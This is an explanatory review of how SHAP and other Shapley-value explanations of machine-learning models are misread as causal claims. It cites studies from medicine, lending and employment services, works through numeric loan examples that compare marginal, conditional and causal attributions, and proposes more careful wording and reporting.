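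None of these remedies deals with hidden confounding. In the subscription company's records, a customer with a discount of 2 had a share of −1. Dividing by 2 gives −0.5, which is the slope of renewal on discounts in the data, so the explanation's sign would be scored as correct even though the true effect of a discount is +0.5.

Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to search for important features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. They posted their paper as a preprint on 30 August 2024, and its public record shows no revised version.

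### Medicine and public health

No review in medicine or public health seems to have counted causal readings in the same way, but reviews do show that SHAP is very common there. Caterson et al. (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research*, found it in 63 of 76 publications and criticised the lack of critical appraisal. In the review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP.

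*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a review of fertility research, describes over-interpretation of explanations as common but gives no figure. It warns that a high attribution for body mass index or supplement use does not mean that changing either would improve the outcome as predicted.

*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of research on a severe gallbladder disease, describes a study in which SHAP identified low blood potassium or sodium as an important predictor. This abnormality was present in 87.7% of patients with the disease and 48.1% of the others. The review objects to calling it a new risk factor "discovered" by AI, because the severity of the illness, its treatment or the timing of the blood tests could explain the association. If the disease itself lowers potassium, correcting the potassium level would not prevent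 the disease.

Some researchers warn against causal readings while making them more likely. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, describes its methods under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis" but states that SHAP does not infer causality. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, the fertility study that warned against causal readings of embryo quality, also suggests that clinicians use feature-level explanations when counselling patients, who might never hear the warning.

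A causal reading of SHAP may be most likely to fail when the causal pattern is complex. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* simulated how exposures at different times of life lead to disease. SHAP agreed well with the true causes when the pattern was simple, but it increasingly picked out variables that did not fit the true causal pathways as the pattern became more complex.

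### Do explanations change beliefs about causes?

The wording of a paper doesn't show what its readers come to believe. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that clinicians can hardly avoid reading explanations causally, and that this can do harm. An explanation that fits what they already believe may strengthen the belief without good reason, and one that conflicts with medical knowledge may lead them to reject a useful model. The paper doesn't test these claims experimentally, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

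Tešić and Hahn (2022) measured causal beliefs most directly, in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They used counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than Shapley values, which divide up a prediction among the input features.

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, some of which plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, or have nothing to do with it, such as owning an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at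 least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it to earn more. The second rating served as the measure of causal belief. People who saw explanations gave stronger recommendations than either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors than the group that saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what Tom should do, not just beliefs about which factors go with high pay.

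The effect was small, with the groups accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.03). There was no effect for the advanced degree or the employment sector, perhaps because people already thought these raised pay.

In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants received a warning that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Explanations again strengthened recommendations when there was no warning. Recommendations were significantly weaker with the warning (p = 0.01) and did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

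This is encouraging for publishers of explanations, but participants saw the warning immediately before they answered, and the experiment did not test whether they would remember it a week later. The explanations were also unusually suggestive of causation, because each one described a single change, such as buying a plant, that would have been enough to change the prediction. A bar chart of SHAP values does not describe such a change, so its effect on causal beliefs may be smaller, but we cannot tell from these experiments by how much.

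### What people add to a bar chart

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied a chart closer to the usual SHAP display. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two as true or false.

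With the bar chart, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly. The chart could not settle whether increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because it contained no information about direction. The right answer to that statement was therefore "cannot infer". Participants did best on such statements when they had seen counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% were right, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. They did significantly worse with the bar chart, and those who wrongly drew a conclusion from it were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

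The study does not measure causal misreading of Shapley values. The bars showed model coefficients or a decision tree's importance scores. The statement was about the *predicted* risk, so someone who got it wrong had misunderstood the model but may not have held a false belief about the disease. Many people also know that excess weight is linked to diabetes, and may have answered from that knowledge although they were told to rely on the explanation. The result does show that readers assume a direction when a chart omits it. Many SHAP summaries also omit direction, because they average the absolute values of the shares so that positive and negative ones don't cancel.

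### Employment counsellors and college degrees

The evidence from real decisions comes from a public employment service in the European Union. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave 156 counsellors an XGBoost model that rated newly unemployed people's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. Counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating and the risk score, while those at three others also saw six features chosen by their SHAP values. All the counsellors could keep or replace the model's rating, and the researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

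The model tended to give people with a college education a higher risk. Counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower these people's ratings, which suggests that they thought such people were at lower risk. Wan and colleagues therefore analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk to see what happened when college education was among the features that SHAP selected.

Seeing explanations of the model's prediction lowered the accuracy of counsellors' final assessments by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list. When it was on the list, accuracy fell by roughly 14 points, a loss about 10.4 points greater (standard error 3.0).

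Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution", in which the counsellor concentrates on the feature that seems wrong and neglects the others. That would fit the false dismissal that the paper on medical models warns about. A degree may well help someone find work, even if registered job seekers with degrees stay unemployed longer for other reasons. A counsellor who read the SHAP list as a claim about the effect of a degree would then be right to disagree with it but wrong to change the forecast.

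The experiment cannot confirm this account because it measured the accuracy of decisions and did not record what counsellors thought caused unemployment. Even their belief about college is an inference from the ratings they changed. The finding that most of the loss came from ratings that counsellors changed is also problematic. If a counsellor keeps a rating, the final assessment is exactly as accurate as the model's, so explanations can affect accuracy only by affecting which ratings counsellors change. Analysing the changed ratings separately therefore conditions on a decision that the explanations may have influenced.

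Another limitation is that the experiment covered only six job centres. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, explains that the researchers could not assign individual counsellors at random for technical reasons, so they assigned whole centres. Local differences between the centres could therefore account for part of the result. The experiment also ran from October 2019 to June 2020, during which the pandemic changed the labour market that the model had learned to predict.

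### A reason for refusal is not a recommendation

A causal misreading can do the most harm to the person the prediction is about. Someone who is refused a loan may want to know why, and also what to change. Researchers call the second problem algorithmic recourse. A Shapley explanation can be correct about why the loan was refused and still be bad advice about what to change.

Suppose a lender calculates a score as

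$$f = 2 \times \text{years in current job} + \text{savings in thousands of pounds} - 5 \times \text{accounts opened in the past year}$$

and lends to anyone who scores at least 15. The average score is 21. An applicant with two years in the job, £9,000 in savings and one recently opened account scores 8. The marginal Shapley values divide the difference of −13.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Share | Change that would reach 15 on its own |
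|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 2 | 8 | −12 | 3.5 more years |
| Savings | £9,000 | £10,000 | −1 | £7,000 more |
| Accounts opened | 1 | 1 | 0 | None, since opening no account adds only 5 |

The short time in the job is the main reason this applicant scores below average, but the applicant can lengthen it only by waiting. Saving £7,000 would get the loan sooner, although savings make up only 1 of the 13 points. Waiting a year without opening another account would also work, because it adds 2 points for the job and 5 for the account, which has a share of zero, and brings the score to exactly 15. The shares compare the applicant with the average, whereas recourse depends on the distance to the lender's threshold and on what the applicant can change.

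Features can also affect one another. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job and quickly saves the £7,000, the time in the current job falls to zero. The score becomes $0 + 16 - 5 = 11$, and the lender refuses again. Tešić and Hahn point out that counterfactual explanations normally rely on the assumption that a change to an input corresponds to something a person can do in the world, but that the vast majority of methods for generating them ignore the world's causal structure. Advice based on Shapley values has the same problem when it treats each feature as something the applicant can change without affecting the others.

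Even advice that gets the loan approved may not help the applicant repay it. Savings may predict repayment because people with steady incomes tend to save. If the applicant borrows £7,000 from a relative and puts it in the bank, the score reaches 15, but the applicant has another debt and no more income to repay the loan with.

A public policy based on the same mistake would affect many more people. Some of the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues reviewed recommended that policy makers increase certain features because their SHAP importance was high. A government could spend years raising such a feature before learning that it predicted the outcome the government wanted without causing it.

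## Which attribution answers which question?

A government deciding which feature to raise needs to know how that feature affects a real outcome, while a bank explaining a refusal needs to show how it arrived at its own score. One set of Shapley values can't answer both questions, even for the same person.

### One applicant, several answers

Suppose a lender calculates the score

$$f = \text{income} + \text{savings},$$

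where both features are standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1. Income affects savings, so that

$$\text{savings} = 0.5 \times \text{income} + C ,$$

where $C$ stands for everything else that affects savings, has mean 0 and is independent of income. The lender accepts scores of −3 or more. An applicant with an income of −2 and savings of −3 scores −5 and gets a refusal. The average score is 0.

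Someone who knows only the applicant's income expects savings of −1 and a score of −3. Someone who knows only the savings expects an income of −1.5 and a score of −4.5. If the savings were *set* to −3, income would stay at its average of 0, and the expected score would be −3. These numbers give the following shares.

| Shapley values | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −2 | −3 |
| Conditional | −1.75 | −3.25 |
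| Causal | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | −3 | −2 |

Every row adds up to −5, but the methods disagree about which feature matters more.

Raising the applicant's income by 1 raises the score by 1 if savings stay the same and by 1.5 if savings respond. None of the shares equals either number, because the shares compare the applicant with the average. Dividing by the applicant's income of −2, as in the remedy that Ragodos and colleagues tested, turns the marginal share into 1 and the asymmetric share into 1.5, but only because the model is linear.

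*Shapley Explanations*, a chapter of the master's thesis *Revisiting Shapley Values* (2022), separates the two effects with two questions an applicant might ask. The first is what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a different income, which is a question about the program. The second is what would happen if they actually earned more, which is a question about the world, where their savings may change too.

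### From the question to the method

The choice of method can follow four steps:

1. Decide whether the question is about the model's output or the real outcome. Here the score is an output and repayment is an outcome.
2. Decide what changes, and compared with what. One can learn a feature's value, type a different number into the program, or change the feature in the world.
3. State the causal assumptions. Learning a value or changing an input requires none about how the features affect one another. Changing the world requires a causal graph, which must include the outcome if the question is about the outcome.
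4. Choose the quantity that fits. If the question is about one particular change, calculate the effect of that change. Shapley values are for dividing a difference among several features.

| Question | Causal assumptions | What to calculate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the entries on the form account for the low score? | None about the world | Marginal values | −2 and −3 |
| How much does each fact help to forecast the score? | None | Conditional values | −1.75 and −3.25 |
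| How does the low score divide between income and savings, if income also gets some credit for its influence on savings? | Income affects savings, with no hidden common cause | Causal values | −2.5 and −2.5 |
| What if the income entry were one unit higher? | None about the world | The model's output for the new entry | +1 |
| What if the applicant earned one unit more? | How this applicant's savings would respond | The effect on the score | +1.5 |
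| Would earning more help the applicant repay? | A graph that includes repayment | The effect on repayment | The score alone can't tell |

The answer of +1.5 depends on more than a graph. If every applicant's income were −1, average savings would be −0.5 and the average score −1.5. This applicant would score lower, because they save 2 units less than usual for their income. If that shortfall persisted, raising their income to −1 would raise their savings to −2.5 and their score to −3.5, which is still too low. A graph and data can be enough to predict an intervention's average result, but predicting one person's result also requires the equation for savings.

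### When to estimate an effect directly

Suppose the score is a perfect forecast of repayment, measured on the same scale. There are still two possible explanations for why savings predict repayment. Savings may help people repay by covering a bad month. Alternatively, $C$ may measure how careful people are with money, and careful people may both save more and repay more reliably. In that case, savings themselves do nothing. The two equations are

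$$\text{repayment} = \text{income} + \text{savings} + \text{noise} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{repayment} = 1.5 \times \text{income} + C + \text{noise} .$$

Substituting the equation for savings into the first gives the second, so both produce the same records. They differ only in what would happen if someone changed an applicant's savings.

| Quantity | Savings help | Savings only reveal care |
|---|---|---|
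| do-Shapley values of income and savings | −2.5 and −2.5 | −3 and 0 |
| Effect on repayment of one more unit of income | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect on repayment of one more unit of savings | 1 | 0 |

The records therefore can't determine either do-Shapley value, but they do determine the effect of income. Since nothing confounds income in this example, a regression of repayment on income alone gives the correct 1.5, whereas one that also includes savings gives 1.

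Someone considering a particular change should estimate the effect of that change directly. This requires identifying one effect instead of one for every coalition, and standard methods also give a margin of error. If the data include the important confounders, double machine learning is one option. The lender can't learn the effect of savings this way without measuring carefulness, but it could run an experiment that pays some randomly chosen applicants to save.

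A network can also estimate the effects of many features at once. *FADO* trains one on simulated causal models, whose true effects are known. For each feature, the network then estimates how the outcome would change if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. On new simulations, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 for linear systems and 0.74 for linear systems with hidden confounders. These simulations came from the same families as the training data, so the figures may overstate accuracy on real records.

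FADO can't solve the problem with savings. When several causal models fit the data, the ideal network returns an average of their effects, weighted by how probable its training makes each model. Moving savings from −1 to 1 changes repayment by 2 in one causal model and by 0 in the other. If training made the two models equally probable, the network would return 1 (before rescaling by the spread of the outcome), which is wrong under both.

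A question such as "Why did this borrower default?" is about a past event, so the effect on an average borrower doesn't answer it. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) define counterfactual Shapley values for such questions, along with two other measures of what led to an event.

### What a zero means

People often look for features with no importance, for example to shorten a form or to check for discrimination. Raskutti and colleagues use the term "null importance" for a precise definition of an irrelevant feature. They distinguish several senses of the term and connect most of them to a fairness criterion, where the feature is a protected attribute such as sex and the model's prediction takes the place of the outcome.

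| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if | Related fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistical | It is independent of the outcome | Demographic parity: predictions are independent of the attribute |
| Conditional statistical | It is independent of the outcome given the other features | Equalized odds: predictions are independent of the attribute given the true outcome |
| Risk-based | The best possible predictions are no worse without it | None given |
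| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Individual fairness, for changes close to a given case |
| Causal | Setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome | Counterfactual fairness: setting the attribute does not change the distribution of predictions |

(Counterfactual fairness is usually defined more strictly, for each individual and not just for the population.)

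The lender's score does not use sex as an input, so sex is irrelevant in the functional sense and its marginal Shapley value is zero. If women in the lender's area earn less than men, their scores will still be lower on average, and the score fails demographic parity. If being a woman is also a cause of the lower pay, the score fails counterfactual fairness too. An auditor therefore has to choose a fairness criterion before deciding whether a Shapley value of zero is reassuring.

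A causal Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues point out that its contributions to different coalitions can cancel. Suppose a lender runs a scheme for people on low incomes and scores them by

$$f = 4 \times \text{savings} - \text{income} .$$

If income joins the coalition first, each unit raises the expected score by 1, because it subtracts 1 directly and adds 2 through savings. If savings are already set, each unit of income lowers the score by 1. These effects average to zero for every applicant, even though a pay rise would raise their scores. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often this cancellation occurs in practice. The null-player property guarantees only that a feature which adds nothing to any coalition gets zero, so a feature that gets zero may still affect the score.

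A lender who wants to drop a question from the form can test the effect directly by refitting the model without that feature and comparing the two models' errors on new data. This measures the feature's risk-based relevance. However, if two features are nearly identical, each will appear dispensable when tested alone, even though dropping both would make the predictions much worse.

### Does anyone need the average?

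In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that a better value function would be enough. They draw on social science research which finds that people explain events by contrast, asking why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that only some contrasts interest them. A Shapley value averages over every coalition, including many contrasts that nobody had in mind. Even the overall comparison with the average output may be artificial, because there may be no real case with that output.

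They illustrate the problem for someone who wants to improve a score with the model

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2 ,$$

where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible score, 2, and a Shapley value of 2. Seeing a positive share for an above-average feature, this person might try to raise $x$ further, but that would lower the score. Causal knowledge about the features can't help here, because there is only one feature.

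When a model multiplies independent features, their Shapley values may not show how much the output would change if one feature changed. In Martin and Haufe's example, $f = x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, so each feature's Shapley value is half the output. At $(1, 100)$ both values are 50, but raising the first feature by one unit adds 100 to the output, while raising the second by one unit adds 1.

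Causal knowledge solves one of the problems that Kumar and colleagues describe. Suppose the lender's records list savings twice, in pounds and in dollars. The conditional share of income then shrinks from −1.75 to −1.33, although the applicant and the predictions are unchanged. If the user specifies that the second column is a copy of the first, asymmetric values give the copy zero and leave the other shares at −3 and −2. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on the user's prior knowledge a significant limitation, but claims about causes in the world need such knowledge anyway.

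They also borrow an example about beetles from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton argues that people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, since it was necessary and neither mutation was. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which agrees with Lipton's ranking. But if the beetle has only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, whereas Lipton thinks people would still prefer the temperature.

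### Choosing the comparison

One reply is to choose a more relevant comparison than the average. Merrick and Taly had already proposed this in *The Explanation Game* (2019), where the user first asks a contrastive question and then selects reference cases to match it. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one borrower's credit score by separate comparisons with all applicants, those who repaid and those who defaulted, and the importance of the variables changes with the reference group.

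Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, develops the idea furthest, arguing that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why. Someone may want to check for bias, validate a model, learn how the world works or decide what to do. The user specifies the alternative outcome of interest and any features to hold fixed, and the method calculates Shapley values only from cases that fit. For example, the refused applicant might want a comparison with people on the same income. Those people's savings average −1 and their scores average −3, so savings account for the whole shortfall of 2 and income gets no share.

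*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses similar cases with the opposite decision as the reference. The closest acceptable case to the refused applicant has an income of −1 and savings of −2, which gives a share of −1 to each feature. This is more useful to the applicant than a comparison with the average, but it isn't a plan, because if the applicant's income rises by 1, savings rise by 0.5 without further effort, and the applicant needs to save only another 0.5.

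These replies address the complaint that the average case is an arbitrary comparison, but not the averaging over coalitions. In the multiplication example, comparing $(1, 100)$ with the single case $(0, 0)$ still gives each input 50. Kumar and colleagues point out, in discussing Merrick and Taly's proposal, that the effect of changing one input to its reference value is only one of the contributions averaged into its Shapley value.

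Their objection is therefore convincing for people who want to know what to change. It is weaker for a bank that has to account for a whole score, because the bank needs some rule for dividing the score among the features, and Shapley's rule at least has known properties. Those properties don't guarantee a sensible ranking, however. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that even exact SHAP scores misrepresent the features' relative influence for some models.

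### Wording the result

Sarpong and Commey object to claims that a feature caused a prediction, that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by that feature's share, or that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". The table gives more accurate wordings for the refused applicant. Where it mentions shares, it uses the marginal values.

| Typical statement | More accurate wording |
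|---|---|
| Low savings caused the low score. | Compared with the average applicant, the savings entry lowers this model's score by 3. |
| One more unit of savings would raise the score by 3. | With the income entry unchanged, one more unit of savings raises the score by 1. |
| Savings matter more than income for repayment. | Savings have a larger share than income in this applicant's score. The shares do not measure effects on repayment. |
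| Sex has no importance, so the score is fair. | The model does not use sex. Average scores for men and women may still differ. |

A statement of a causal value should include the assumptions behind it, for example, "If income affects savings, and no hidden cause affects both, income's share of the score is −2.5."

Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report. They illustrate it with a model of credit risk.

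| Item | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted decision trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| Features and how the results are displayed | 14 columns of data |
| Reference cases | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Orderings, path or sampling | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Properties satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry and several others |
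| Approximation error | None |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model's parameters are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012, a measure of how badly the shares predict the output's response to random changes |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows how short such a report can be, but it needs some corrections. The calculation is exact only for the chosen 1,000 rows, and another sample would give slightly different shares. The example also gives no measure of stability, although one is on the checklist. Its warning that marginal values give correlated features too little joint credit does not follow from correlation alone. In the loan case, income and savings have a correlation of 0.5, yet their marginal shares add up to the full −5.

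The checklist is designed for explanations of a model's output and has no separate item for causal assumptions. A study that makes causal claims should also report the causal graph and the evidence for it, any hidden confounders that could matter, and how the answer changes under other plausible graphs. If the claim is about the outcome, the study also needs to show that the effects it relies on are identifiable.
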